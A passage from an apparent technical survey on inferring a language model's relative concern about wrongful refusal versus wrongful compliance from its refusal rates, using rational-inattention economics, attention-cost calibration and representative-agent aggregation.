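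Each of the table's three rows describes a cost function with nearly all of its relevant curvature spread evenly over a short stretch. Each function produces refusal rates of exactly 80% and 30% when combined with the stake ratio in its row.

| Where the curvature lies | Break-even belief | Stake ratio | What is costly for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.222 to 0.278 | 0.25 | 3 | Becoming confident that a request is benign |
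| 0.400 to 0.600 | 0.50 | 1 | Moving away from even odds at all |
| 0.606 to 0.727 | 0.667 | 0.5 | Becoming confident that a request is harmful |

The first system puts a high weight on avoiding harm but has difficulty establishing that a request is harmless, so it complies as soon as the probability of harm falls a little below its threshold of 0.25. The third puts more weight on avoiding wrongful refusals and has difficulty confirming harm, so it refuses as soon as the probability rises a little above 0.667. The refusal rates don't distinguish the two systems. The tangent line also lies above both curves in every row, because subtracting a convex function from a straight line leaves a concave curve, so the choices are optimal as well as consistent with the slopes.

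Partial knowledge of K can help. Suppose the evaluator knew that K is the same for both states, so that becoming 80% sure of harm takes as much attention as becoming 80% sure of innocence. The curvature between 0.273 and 0.727 would then be symmetric around 0.5, and the remaining stretch, from 0.222 to 0.273, would lower m. That would rule out stake ratios below 1, so wrongful compliance would be at least as bad as wrongful refusal, but every ratio from 1 up to 3.5 would remain possible. Symmetry is also a strong assumption about a language model, because people often disguise harmful requests but have little reason to disguise benign ones.

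### A known cost with unknown values

The derivation holds the choices fixed and varies the cost. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, instead fix the cost and ask which patterns of choice an analyst could rule out in a single decision problem, knowing the chooser's attention cost exactly but nothing about its utilities. The analyst can rule out practically none, apart from patterns that the chooser could not produce at any finite cost. For any feasible pattern, and any margin of error however small, another pattern within that margin is optimal for some utility function, and the analyst could not distinguish the two with any finite set of data.

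Their argument uses convex analysis. For each pattern of choice P, let C(P) be the lowest attention cost that can produce it. A pattern P is optimal for utility u if no other pattern P′ does better after subtracting its cost, which one can rearrange as

C(P′) ≥ C(P) + Σ_s μ(s) Σ_a u(a,s)[P′(a|s) − P(a|s)] for every P′.

In the refusal test, P is a point in a square, with the refusal rate on harmful requests along one side and the rate on benign requests along the other. C is a surface above the square. The right-hand side of the inequality is a plane that meets the surface at P and never rises above it. Because C is convex, the surface is shaped like a bowl or a valley, so a plane can touch it from below at any point inside the square, and the tilt of that plane gives the utilities.

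With a Shannon cost and κ = 1, the surface at the point (0.8, 0.3) has a slope of 0.59 in the harmful direction and −0.52 in the benign direction. Dividing the magnitudes by the prior of 0.5 gives gains of 1.19 from refusing a harmful request and 1.05 from complying with a benign one, the values used in the running example. The same procedure also works at (0.3, 0.8), where the system refuses 30% of harmful requests and 80% of benign ones. The Shannon cost then fits a system that gains 1.05 by complying with a harmful request and 1.19 by refusing a benign one. An evaluator who assumed a Shannon cost could not reject it from this pattern, and would have to conclude that the system's values were backwards.

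A few choice patterns are inconsistent with the Shannon cost. A chooser with this cost never uses an output in one state while avoiding it entirely in another, so it cannot refuse every harmful request and only 30% of benign ones. It can, however, refuse 99.9% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones, so Lipnowski and Ravid say the restriction has little practical relevance. They also credit Caplin, Dean and Leahy with an earlier proof for posterior-separable costs that constructs the utilities from the slopes of K at the revealed posteriors. Lipnowski and Ravid's own result covers a much larger class of costs.

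Lipnowski and Ravid show that the result does not depend on indifference if three conditions hold: more information always costs strictly more, there are at least as many states as outputs, and the chooser can vary its information flexibly enough. Almost every feasible pattern is then the only optimal one for some utility function. This matters because a chooser that doesn't care which output it produces can behave in any way at all, so indifference would explain any mistakes trivially. If learning were free, for instance, only an indifferent chooser would make mistakes. The refusal test meets the second condition with two states and two outputs, but adding an option to ask the user for clarification would violate it. The same problem made mixtures of refusing, complying and asking a knife-edge case under a posterior-separable cost. Costs that are strictly convex in the distribution of posteriors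 avoid this problem, but posterior-separable costs are not strictly convex in that sense.

### What a second menu adds

The impossibility result concerns a single menu, but choices from one menu do restrict what the same chooser can do with another. Lipnowski and Ravid show that, for smooth attention costs that keep the chooser from ever becoming certain, most patterns of choice from a large menu determine exactly what the chooser would do with any smaller menu drawn from it. Choices from the large menu reveal the utilities, up to amounts that don't affect choice, and we can combine these with the known cost to predict choices from the smaller menus.

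This also makes a hypothetical cost testable without knowing the utilities. An evaluator can divide each output's frequency in a given state by its overall frequency. Under the Shannon choice rule, the ratio between these numbers for any two outputs in use must stay the same when the menu changes. For refusing and complying on harmful requests, the ratio is (0.8/0.55) ÷ (0.2/0.45), or about 3.27. The evaluator might then let the system ask for clarification as well. If the ratio moves to 5 while the system still uses both original outputs, either the cost is not Shannon, or the system's values or unit cost changed with the menu.

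Such a test can reject some costs without settling on one. Lipnowski and Ravid work through a dataset with three outputs, three equally likely states and three menus. The data are consistent with a Shannon cost at any unit cost, but not with a cost equal to the Shannon measure raised to a power above 1. They are also consistent with a log-likelihood-ratio cost, provided that distinguishing any state from another costs the same in both directions, and in that case they do not restrict how large any of those costs are. An analyst with only a list of candidate costs can test each one, but Lipnowski and Ravid know of no immediate way to extend their prediction about smaller menus to an analyst who is unsure which cost is right.

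### Values and ways of planning

AI safety researchers reached a similar impasse with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually so that a machine can learn what a person wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and wants to recover R.

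They show that every reward function R is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that ignores R and produces the observed behaviour. Two other pairs of planner and reward function are nearly as trivial. In one, the agent gets a reward for whatever it does and plans perfectly. In the other, it gets a penalty for whatever it does and plans as badly as possible.

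Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity. If we measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, the trivial pairs are among the simplest. For any sensible pair (p, R), the pair that reverses both the planner and the reward is about equally simple and produces the same behaviour. They prove both points for suitable programming languages. They also conjecture that a sensible account of a human is much more complex than the trivial ones, and they support this with informal arguments, such as how much detail it takes to describe a single bias.

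In these terms, a rational-inattention model restricts the planner by requiring the agent to form its beliefs by Bayes' rule, choose the best output given those beliefs, and learn optimally given its attention cost. These requirements exclude the trivial pairs. A system that valued all outputs equally and had a positive attention cost would never learn anything, so it could not refuse harmful and benign requests at different rates. Reversed values are also excluded, because if g_H and g_B were both negative, the two NIAS inequalities would require −g_B to be at least 2.7 times −g_H and −g_H to be at least 3.5 times −g_B, which is impossible. If the model is right, the refusal rates therefore show that the system prefers to refuse harmful requests and comply with benign ones.

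However, this conclusion comes from the model's assumptions. Suppose a developer trained a system to refuse harmful requests but mixed up the labels for one category, so the system refuses the wrong requests in that category. An analyst using a rational-inattention model would conclude that the system prefers harm there, when it actually misclassifies the requests. No test on a single decision problem could expose this error, since almost any pattern of refusals is optimal for some values. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same objection to revealed preference in general, arguing that an agent that fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

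Their problem also arises within the model, on a smaller scale. The attention cost is part of the planner, and the table above lists three pairs of costs and stake ratios that produce identical behaviour. Picking the most convenient cost would be another appeal to simplicity. For these data, a Shannon cost yields a stake ratio of 1.13 and a quadratic cost yields 1.11, but this agreement is not evidence that the true ratio is near 1.1. Both functions are symmetric between the states and have fairly even curvature, and nobody has shown that a language model's attention cost has either property.

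Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring an agent's preferences from its choices requires "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They argue that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but hope that a minimal set of them, together with enough data, would let us infer the rest.

### Assumptions and data that restore content

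*Foundations for Optimal Inattention* (Ellis, 2017) shows that, under such assumptions, sufficiently varied choice data can reveal both values and attention costs. In its model, the chooser learns by sorting states into groups. It knows which group the true state belongs to but cannot distinguish states within a group, and each way of sorting has its own cost. The analyst sees what the chooser would pick from every possible menu in every state. If all useful information has a positive cost, these choices identify the chooser's prior, the information it uses in each menu, its utilities and its attention costs, except that utilities and costs can be rescaled together without changing the choices.

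The analyst first measures utility with options whose results do not depend on the state, as Caplin and Dean also proposed. If the chooser acts differently in two states, it must be able to tell them apart, so its choices reveal its information. To find the cost of sorting the states in a particular way, the analyst offers a safe option alongside bets that pay off only for a chooser who has sorted them that way. The smallest prize for which the chooser gives up the safe option measures that cost. With several ways of sorting, the analyst may have to repeat this in stages and add up the differences.

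Choices can also contradict the model. Under the model, removing an option the chooser never uses must not change its other choices, because its best plan is still available and no better one has been added. If a system never asks for clarification, an evaluator could test this by removing the option to ask. A change in the system's refusal rates would count against optimal attention, whatever its values or attention costs.

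Ellis contrasts this with an earlier result by Van Zandt, who found that hidden learning has no testable implications when the analyst sees choices in only one state. Even when the analyst sees choices in every state, a chooser with fixed information, one with a hard limit on attention and one with attention costs can all behave identically on a single menu. They differ only in how they respond when the menu changes.

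This is hard to use with language models mainly because sorting states into groups makes the choice in each state deterministic, apart from ties, but the system in the refusal test refuses 80% of harmful requests, not all or none. An evaluator could make the outputs deterministic by treating the exact wording of each request as a separate state and switching off random sampling. But identifying the attention costs would then require options whose payoffs vary from one wording to another, in far more combinations than anyone could test.

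A more modest approach is to have the system choose before it can learn anything about the request. Caplin and Dean note that researchers could recover a chooser's prior from choices it makes before it can learn anything about the state. If the prior is known instead, such choices reveal the stake ratio. Suppose the evaluator hides the request, tells the system that 40% of requests like it are harmful, and asks it to refuse or comply. Refusing is better if 0.4g_H is greater than 0.6g_B, so a refusal implies a stake ratio of at least 1.5. If the system then complies when the stated share is 30%, the ratio is at most 2.33. These two answers would narrow the range from 0.375–3.5 to 1.5–2.33 without any assumption about the attention cost. The evaluator would need to trust that the system takes the stated percentage as its prior and applies the same values to a request it cannot see as to one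 it can.

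## Recovering values once the attention cost is known

An evaluator who knew a system's attention cost could narrow the range of stake ratios, from 0.375 to 3.5, to a single number. To do this, the evaluator would run the tangent-line solution backwards, starting from the posteriors that the outputs reveal and working out which utilities would make them optimal. The calculation is simple, but evaluators can easily trust it too much, because in the refusal test different costs put the ratio on different sides of 1.

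### From choices back to utilities

At an optimum, producing an output slightly more often in some state must add as much to the attention cost as it adds to expected utility. Otherwise the system could do better by changing how often it produces that output. Lipnowski and Ravid turn this into an exact condition. If the cost is smooth and posterior-separable and every output occurs in every state, the system's choices are optimal exactly when

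u(a,s) = ∇K(γ_a)(s) + λ(s)

for every output a and state s. Here γ_a is the posterior that output a reveals. To find the gradient term ∇K(γ_a)(s), draw the tangent to K at γ_a and read off its height at the edge of the graph where state s is certain. The last term, λ(s), can differ between states but is the same for every output. It appears because the output probabilities in each state have to add up to one. The system can refuse more harmful requests only by complying with fewer of them, so only the difference in utility between the two outputs affects what it does.

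For the Shannon cost, K(γ) is κ Σ_s γ(s) ln γ(s), apart from a constant, and the tangent at γ_a meets the edge for state s at a height of κ ln γ_a(s). Bayes' rule gives γ_a(s) = μ(s)P(a|s)/P(a). Since κ ln μ(s) is the same for every output, we can move it into the state term, which leaves

u(a,s) = κ ln[P(a|s)/P(a)] + λ(s).

An output's utility in a state therefore depends on how much more often the system produces it in that state than overall. The table applies the formula to the refusal test, with λ(s) set to zero.

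| Output | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | κ ln(0.80/0.55) = 0.375κ | κ ln(0.30/0.55) = −0.606κ |
| Comply | κ ln(0.20/0.45) = −0.811κ | κ ln(0.70/0.45) = 0.442κ |
| Gain from the right output | 1.186κ | 1.048κ |

The stake ratio is 1.186 ÷ 1.048, or 1.13. On this reading the system minds wrongful compliance slightly more than wrongful refusal.

### What the formula leaves open

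The data reveal only differences within a column of the table, because the system cannot choose whether a request is harmful. They therefore do not show whether the system would rather receive harmful or benign requests, or which of the two mistakes leaves it worse off in absolute terms. The stake ratio is unaffected because it compares two losses, each measured against the right output in the same state.

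The absolute scale of the stakes is also unknown. A second system that refuses 92% of harmful requests and 12% of benign ones would have gains of about 2.4κ and 2.1κ, twice the first system's multiples of κ. It might care twice as much about both mistakes, or its unit cost of attention, κ, might be half as large. An evaluator can tell that the two systems have the same stake ratio, but cannot tell which cares more about harm without measuring κ for each.

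If the system never produces an output, the data give only an upper limit on that output's utility. In the clarifying-question example the limit is about 0.70κ, so asking could be worth 0.69κ, or the system could have a strong aversion to it. If an output occurs in some states but not others, the data likewise give only an upper limit on its utility in the states where it is missing.

The formula also requires K to have a single slope at each revealed posterior. Denti derives a version that holds for every posterior-separable cost by replacing the gradient with a set of slopes wherever K has a kink. For example, if the slope of the Shannon function jumped by κ at 0.222, the refusal data would fit any stake ratio from 1.13 to 1.55. De Oliveira and Mensch note that all the commonly used cost functions are differentiable, so economists rarely have this problem, but nobody chose those functions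 to describe neural networks.

Some costs outside the posterior-separable class cause less trouble. Lipnowski and Ravid show that a smooth cost behaves like a posterior-separable one for small changes in information, so the same formula applies with a K that fits the cost near the observed choices. If the true cost were the square of the Shannon measure, that K would be a multiple of the Shannon function, so both gains would change by the same factor and the stake ratio would still be 1.13.

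### Four costs and four answers

Adding a linear function of the posterior to K changes nothing, because the posteriors average to the prior and λ(s) absorbs the extra terms. We can therefore leave linear terms out of cost functions. In the table, x is the posterior probability that the request is harmful, and every row fits refusal rates of 80% and 30% exactly.

| K(x) | Gain from refusing a harmful request | Gain from complying with a benign one | Stake ratio |
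|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, κ[x ln x + (1−x) ln(1−x)] | 1.186κ | 1.048κ | 1.13 |
| Quadratic, kx² | 0.531k | 0.480k | 1.11 |
| 1/(2x) | 6.05 | 3.13 | 1.94 |
| 1/(2(1−x)) | 2.38 | 3.51 | 0.68 |

The third row implies that wrongful compliance is nearly twice as bad as wrongful refusal, while the fourth implies that wrongful refusal is about one and a half times as bad. Both rows use the same choices and differ only in the assumed attention cost, so that assumption determines which mistake the system seems to mind more.

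The function 1/(2x) rises steeply as x approaches zero, which makes it hard to become confident that a request is benign. Its curvature is 35 times greater at 0.222 than at 0.727. If a system with this cost still gets down to 0.222 before complying, the formula implies that it places a high value on not complying with harmful requests. The mirror-image function, 1/(2(1−x)), makes it hard to become confident that a request is harmful, so the effort behind each refusal suggests a strong dislike of refusing benign requests.

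The two symmetric costs, Shannon and quadratic, belong to the same family, based on Tsallis entropy, which Caplin and colleagues discuss as a way to generalise the Shannon cost. In this family, K is proportional to the sum of γ(s)^σ over the states, divided by σ − 1. The Shannon cost is the limit as σ approaches 1, and σ = 2 gives the quadratic cost. With σ = ½ the stake ratio is 1.15. An evaluator who varied σ from ½ to 2 would see the estimate move only between 1.11 and 1.15, and might wrongly conclude that it was robust, even though none of these costs allows harm to be harder to recognise than innocence.

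The Shannon cost is also the usual choice in work on AI. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026), for example, adopts it together with the logit choice rule that follows from it. This is convenient for building a measure, but using it to infer values amounts to assuming that harmful and benign requests are equally hard to recognise. The refusal test shows how much the inferred values can depend on that assumption.

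### One set of values across several menus

We can test the recovered utilities by using them to predict what the system would choose from fewer options. The unknown λ(s) does not affect these predictions, because it adds the same amount to the utility of every output in a given state, whichever options are available.

Lipnowski and Ravid give an example with three outputs and three equally likely states, which we can adapt to refusals. Suppose an evaluator sorts requests into harmful ones, benign ones, and detailed ones that need no clarification. Complying is wrong for the first kind, refusing is wrong for the second, and asking for clarification is wrong for the third. For each kind, the system gives the wrong output 20% of the time and each of the other two 40%. Each output then has an overall frequency of one third, and under the Shannon formula an output is worth κ ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69κ,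 less where it is wrong than where it is right.

If we remove the option to ask, the Shannon choice rule with these utilities predicts that the system will refuse two thirds of harmful requests, one third of benign ones and half of the detailed ones. Lipnowski and Ravid specify the same frequencies for the smaller menu, so one set of utilities explains the choices from both menus. Rescaling the remaining frequencies gives the same prediction in this symmetrical case, but not in general. The Shannon rule weights each output by how often the system produces it overall, and removing one output changes those overall frequencies for the others.

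Such predictions work often but not always. Choices from the larger menu must reveal a utility for every output in every state, which is why Lipnowski and Ravid's theorem requires a cost whose slope becomes infinite near certainty, as the Shannon cost's does. The recovered utilities must also imply a single optimal response in the smaller menu. Ties are possible but rare, just as a line resting against a curve rarely touches it at more than one point. The theorem also requires either at least as many states as outputs or a strictly convex cost, which is why the example includes a third kind of request.

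When an evaluator has data from several menus, the cycle test checks whether one set of utilities fits them all. For two outputs used in the same menu, the gradients of K give the difference in their utilities in each state. The evaluator adds the change in utility from refusing to complying, calculated from one menu, to the change from complying back to refusing, calculated from another. If the utilities are the same in both menus, the total must be zero in every state. In the example, for harmful requests, complying is worth 0.69κ less than refusing both in the menu with asking and in the menu without it, so the total is zero. Lipnowski and Ravid compare the condition to Kirchhoff's voltage law, by which the voltages around any closed loop in a circuit sum to zero.

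Longer loops can pass through more menus, but most of them are combinations of shorter ones. With the three outputs and three menus of the original example, checking two loops is enough, which gives six equations when there are three states. Checking fewer loops can let inconsistent data pass. The test is incomplete if the system never uses some available outputs, because a zero sum for the outputs it does use does not show that ignoring the others was optimal.

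The test can require a lot of data. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out a cost equal to the square of the Shannon measure. Given the same choices from the larger menu, this cost predicts that the system will refuse 67.5% of harmful requests once it cannot ask, compared with 66.7% under the Shannon cost. Even if the evaluator knew the larger menu's frequencies exactly, they would need about 14,000 harmful requests for that gap to reach twice the sampling error. Passing the test with a few hundred requests would therefore be little evidence for the assumed cost.

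### Estimating the cost from known payoffs

The four costs fit the refusal test equally well, but they predict different behavior when both mistakes matter twice as much. With the cost 1/(2x), the system would stop refusing benign requests but would still comply with a fifth of the harmful ones. With its mirror image, the system would refuse every harmful request but would still refuse 27% of the benign ones. Experimenters can't simply double how much a mistake matters to a system, but they can double payoffs that they set themselves. This suggests first estimating the attention cost in tasks with known payoffs, then using it to recover values in tasks where they are unknown.

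With two states, each calibration task tells the experimenter how much the slope of K changes between the two revealed posteriors. The tangent-line solution requires

K′(p_R) − K′(p_C) = g_H + g_B,

and the experimenter knows the right-hand side. Suppose a system earns 1.19 points for refusing a harmful request and 1.05 for complying with a benign one, and it refuses 80% and 30%. The slope of K must then rise by 2.24 between 0.222 and 0.727. This one task already rules out the two lopsided costs, since they would need payoffs in a ratio of 1.94 or 0.68. The Shannon and quadratic costs both survive, but their predictions differ once the points double, as the tangent-line solution showed.

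Caplin and colleagues show how to recover the cost without a list of candidates. Their method takes the posteriors whose cost is in question, such as 0.727 and 0.222, and traces a straight line to each from the prior, keeping each output's overall frequency fixed. At each point along these lines, the experimenter finds payoffs that lead the chooser to stop there. Halfway, at posteriors of 0.614 and 0.361, a Shannon chooser with κ = 1 needs payoffs of about 0.53 and 0.50. Because the chooser stops there, the value of learning slightly more equals its cost, and that value can be calculated from the payoffs. Adding up these marginal costs from the prior to the final posteriors gives 0.13, the attention cost in the running example.

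If the cost is known to be posterior-separable, the experimenter can use a quicker method, which is to add an option that needs no learning and adjust its payoffs until the chooser is indifferent between taking it blindly and examining the request. In the running example, this is the option from the Ignorance Equivalence axiom, worth 0.71 on average. Examining the request yields 0.84 before the attention cost, so the cost must again be 0.13. This method needs much less data, but the experimenter has to find the right payoff in both states, and indifference is hard to observe in a system that answers each request only once.

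Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, give another method. They work out attention costs the way an economist works out a firm's costs from how much it produces at each price, with accuracy in place of output and reward in place of price. In the guessing task described earlier, a Shannon chooser that is right 60% of the time for a reward of 1 would be right 69%, 77% and 84% of the time for rewards of 2, 3 and 4. The first 10 percentage points of accuracy above chance became worth acquiring as the reward rose from 0 to 1, the next 9 as it rose from 1 to 2, and so on. The attention cost of being right 84% of the time must therefore lie between 0.46 and 0.80 units of reward. More reward levels would narrow these limits, and the true figure for this chooser is about 0.61.

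Denti generalises the idea to any number of states and outputs. The experimenter shrinks the payoffs in a menu towards those of a single fixed option and, at each scale, records how valuable the chooser's information would have been at full stakes. Averaging this value over all scales from zero to one gives the net benefit of being able to learn, and subtracting that from the gross benefit at full stakes gives the cost. Denti proves that, with a rich enough collection of menus, the data determine a posterior-separable K except for a linear term. This is enough for the inversion formula because linear terms drop out of it.

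### Carrying the cost over to unknown values

The second stage assumes that the K describing how the system learns in the calibration tasks also applies to the task where its values are unknown, which the calibration tasks cannot check. To recover the stake ratio, K only needs to have the same shape in both settings, because multiplying it by a constant changes both gains by the same factor. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) makes a similar division in consumer choice, letting the unit cost of information vary with observed features of the market while keeping the Shannon form fixed. To learn how strongly the system cares, and not just the ratio, an evaluator would also need the unit cost to be the same in both settings.

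The shape of the attention cost function is unlikely to carry over between tasks with different states. We can't learn whether a model finds harmful requests harder to recognise than benign ones by measuring how hard it finds counting dots. The calibration should therefore use the same kinds of requests as the refusal test and change only the payoffs. For example, the evaluator could ask the model to classify requests as harmful or benign and tell it how many points each correct answer earns.

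The points announced in the calibration task may not be the system's utilities. Lipnowski and Ravid note that experimenters with human subjects either assume that utility is linear in money or pay in "probability points", which raise the chance of winning a fixed prize. A language model has no obvious reason to value points. If it tries to earn them as instructed but also dislikes labelling a harmful request as benign, its stakes in the task will be a mixture of the announced payoffs and the values the evaluator is trying to measure. Suppose the model has a Shannon attention cost and acts on a stake ratio of 1.13, although the announced payoffs are equal. The evaluator would attribute the difference to an asymmetric attention cost, and would then leave part of the model's concern about harm out of the final estimate. Researchers can avoid this problem with networks they train themselves on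 a known loss, provided the loss describes what the finished network is optimising.

The calibration also has to cover the same range of beliefs as the target task. If its payoffs produce posteriors only between 0.222 and 0.727, the experimenter can't learn the shape of K outside that interval. The system that refuses 92% of harmful requests and 12% of benign ones has revealed posteriors of 0.88 and 0.08, so the experimenter would need to raise the payoffs until the calibration covered both.

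A change in the prior is harder to deal with. If half the requests in the calibration are harmful, the evaluator cannot tell whether the same K applies to ordinary traffic, where perhaps one in a hundred is. Denti and colleagues link the practice of attaching costs to posteriors, instead of to the experiment that produces them, to known difficulties in applying rational inattention to games and other settings where the model also determines beliefs. The safest calibration keeps the share of harmful requests the same as in the target task, but the evaluator still has to assume that the system's own prior is the same in both.

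## Averaging over many choosers: the representative-agent result

Calibration requires a separate task with payoffs that the evaluator knows. Without knowing the attention cost, the evaluator can instead pool the choices of many choosers and measure how the pooled choices respond to a change in one output. This works even if the choosers differ in their tastes and attention costs. However, it shows only how such changes affect utility, so the stake ratio stays unknown.

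### From many choosers to one

A representative agent is a single fictitious chooser whose optimal choices equal the average choices of a varied population. *Identification With Additively Separable Heterogeneity* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2019) gives conditions under which a population has a representative agent, and rationally inattentive choosers can meet those conditions.

Suppose every member of the population has the same prior μ and the same utility u(a,s), which depends on an observed attribute x_a of output a. In the refusal test, the attribute might be the number of sources of help listed in a refusal, and the number of warnings in a compliant answer. Member i also has a private taste ε_i(a) for each output, which is the same in every state, and a posterior-separable attention cost with its own convex function K_i. Each member knows its tastes and costs when it decides what to learn,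 but the evaluator does not know them. The attributes must be independent of the tastes and costs, so that members who face many warnings have the same mix of tastes and costs as members who face few.

The first step is to simplify each member's problem. If K_i is strictly convex and exact ties have zero probability, the member has one best plan for learning and acting, and that plan pairs each output it uses with a single posterior. The frequencies P_i(a|s) then reveal the whole plan through Bayes' rule. We can therefore treat the member as choosing these frequencies directly, to maximise

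Σ_s Σ_a μ(s)P_i(a|s)u(a,s) + D_i(P_i), where D_i(P_i) = Σ_a P_i(a)[ε_i(a) − K_i(γ_a)].

The first term contains everything the members share, and D_i contains everything private to member i. This version of the problem is also easier to average, because P_i is a short list of numbers and the average of several such lists is another valid list. A plan over posteriors, by contrast, is a probability distribution over infinitely many possible beliefs.

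The second step is Allen and Rehbeck's aggregation theorem. Imagine a planner who has to produce given average frequencies P and may divide them among the members in any way. Let D̄(P) be the highest average of the private terms D_i that the planner can achieve. The shared term depends only on P, however the planner divides it up. If the planner can also choose P, it cannot do better than to let all the members choose for themselves, because no member's choice restricts another's. The members' average choices therefore maximise

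Σ_s Σ_a μ(s)P(a|s)u(a,s) + D̄(P),

which is the problem of a single representative agent. Independence ensures that D̄ stays the same when the attributes change. The evaluator needs only the average frequencies in each state, and does not have to work out how tastes and costs vary across the population.

### The cross-effect ratio

Let V be the highest total the representative agent can reach, as a function of the utilities u(a,s). A small increase in u(a,s) raises V at the rate μ(s)P(a|s), because the agent already produces output a in state s that often and would gain negligibly from readjusting its choices. The frequencies μ(s)P(a|s) are therefore the first derivatives of V. Since the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function, a small increase in u(a,s) changes P(b|s) by as much as an equal increase in u(b,s) changes P(a|s).

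The evaluator can change attributes but not utilities. If x_a affects only output a and x_b affects only output b, the effect of x_a on P(b|s) is the common cross-effect multiplied by the marginal utility of x_a, and the effect of x_b on P(a|s) is the same cross-effect multiplied by the marginal utility of x_b. Dividing one by the other cancels the cross-effect, provided it isn't zero:

[∂P(b|s)/∂x_a] ÷ [∂P(a|s)/∂x_b] = [∂u(a,s)/∂x_a] ÷ [∂u(b,s)/∂x_b].

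Suppose warnings and sources of help matter to the systems only when a request is harmful. Adding one source of help to refusals lowers the compliance rate on harmful requests from 20% to 14%. Adding one warning to compliant answers instead lowers the refusal rate from 80% to 77%. The drops are 6 and 3 percentage points, a ratio of 2, so a source of help adds twice as much to the value of refusing as a warning adds to the value of complying.

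The formula holds within a state only if the attributes matter in that state alone. Otherwise an attribute also affects choices by changing what is worth learning. In the running example with a Shannon cost, a small increase in the value of refusing benign requests makes the system lean further towards refusing by default. This raises the refusal rate on harmful requests by 74% as much as an equal increase in the value of refusing harmful requests would. Suppose a source of help added as much value as a warning to refusals of harmful requests, but also added the same amount to refusals of benign requests. The formula applied to harmful requests would then give a ratio of 1.74 when the true ratio is 1. If each attribute has the same effect in every state, the evaluator can avoid this error by using overall frequencies instead of frequencies within a state.

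Evaluators can also multiply two ratios that share an attribute at the same level to get a comparison they never observed directly, as Allen and Rehbeck (2019) show in *Supplement to "Identification with Additively Separable Heterogeneity"*. For example, if the first source of help is worth two warnings and the second is worth one, the second is worth half as much as the first.

### What the baseline convention leaves out

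These ratios determine utility only after the evaluator fixes a scale and a starting point. The evaluator can set the scale by giving one warning a value of 1. The sign comes from the data, since making an output more valuable can only make it more frequent. The evaluator sets the starting point by giving each output zero utility at some baseline level of its attribute. A refusal with no sources of help and a compliant answer with no warnings then both have zero utility by convention, whether or not the request is harmful.

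The evaluator of the refusal test wanted to measure the stake ratio, which compares the utilities of refusing and complying at the baseline, but this convention sets those utilities equal. No choice of baseline avoids this. If we add any amount c(a,s) to the utility of output a in state s and subtract Σ_s Σ_a μ(s)P(a|s)c(a,s) from D̄, the representative agent's problem stays the same and D̄ remains concave. Two populations with stake ratios of 3 and 0.5 could therefore produce the same table of attribute values.

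Pooling also weakens the limits of 0.375 and 3.5 that NIAS placed on the stake ratio. NIAS applies to each member's own utilities, which include its private tastes. The members who refuse most often tend to be those with a taste for refusing, so the shared part of utility need not justify every refusal by itself.

Assuming symmetry recovers some information about the baseline. Allen and Rehbeck's supplement shows that if relabelling the outputs leaves D̄ unchanged, outputs that the population produces more often must have at least as much utility, even without any variation in attributes. But in the refusal test, the evaluator must swap "refuse" and "comply" in both states at once, because swapping them in only one would change what the outputs reveal and therefore the attention cost. The resulting condition, 0.6g_H + 0.4g_B ≥ 0, rules out only populations that would do better, on balance,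 by swapping their answers in both states.

### Welfare, new settings and unlabelled requests

Once the evaluator knows how attributes move utility, the representative agent's problem also gives the average change in welfare, meaning the utility members obtain minus their attention costs. Because choice frequencies are the derivatives of V, adding them up along a path of utility changes gives the change in V, much as economists compute consumer surplus from the area under a demand curve. In units where a warning is worth 1, a source of help raises the utility of refusing harmful requests by 2. The refusal rate rises from 80% to 86%, so if it rises steadily, the gain is about 0.5 × 2 × 0.83 = 0.83 warnings' worth of utility per request. This figure includes any change in attention costs, even though nobody has measured them.

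The result also limits what the population would do in a setting the evaluator has not tried. For any two settings x and x′, average choices must satisfy

Σ_s Σ_a μ(s)[P(a|s,x) − P(a|s,x′)] · [u(a,s;x) − u(a,s;x′)] ≥ 0.

Outputs must therefore become more frequent, on balance, when they become more valuable. Suppose the evaluator adds both one source of help and one warning. Compared with the baseline, the value of refusing rises by 2 and the value of complying rises by 1, so the refusal rate on harmful requests cannot fall below 80%. Compared with adding only the source of help, the value of complying rises by 1, so the refusal rate cannot exceed 86%. Longer chains of settings give further inequalities of the same kind.

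These inequalities also help when attributes come in whole numbers, as warnings do. The ratio of 2 assumes that the refusal rate changes linearly, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as a whole source of help. The evaluator can instead pair one source of help with several warnings. If refusals stay above 80% with one warning and fall below 80% with three, a source of help is worth between one and three warnings. Allen and Rehbeck's supplement proves that inequalities of this kind contain everything the model implies about utility. They work like NIAC, with D̄ in place of the attention cost, and D̄ cancels around each cycle.

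The analysis so far assumes that the evaluator knows which requests are harmful. Logs of ordinary traffic usually lack these labels, and the evaluator may know only that the system refused 55% of requests. The approach still works if utility is the sum of a part that depends on the attribute and a part that depends on the state, u(a,s) = w_a(x_a) + G_a(s), and the attributes are independent of the state, tastes and costs. The state is then another hidden source of variation to average over, and the cross-effect ratio applies to overall frequencies.

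That assumption is a strong one for refusals. A warning would have to add as much to the value of answering a recipe request as to the value of answering a question about poisons, and operators would have to attach warnings no more often to riskier traffic. Even if both conditions held, unlabelled data would not be enough to estimate the stake ratio, because it depends entirely on the G_a(s) terms that the method averages away.

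### The same choices from random utility

D̄ combines taste variation with attention costs, and it may be impossible to tell from one set of choices how much of each there is. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) prove this for a broad class of models. They start from a random utility model and use the distribution of its random terms to build a generalised version of Shannon's entropy. A rationally inattentive chooser whose cost is the expected fall in this entropy then makes the same choices with the same probabilities as the random utility model. Each such inattention model also has a random utility counterpart, in which options that the chooser never picks have a utility of minus infinity. The published version, *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), specifies that the match holds for one given prior.

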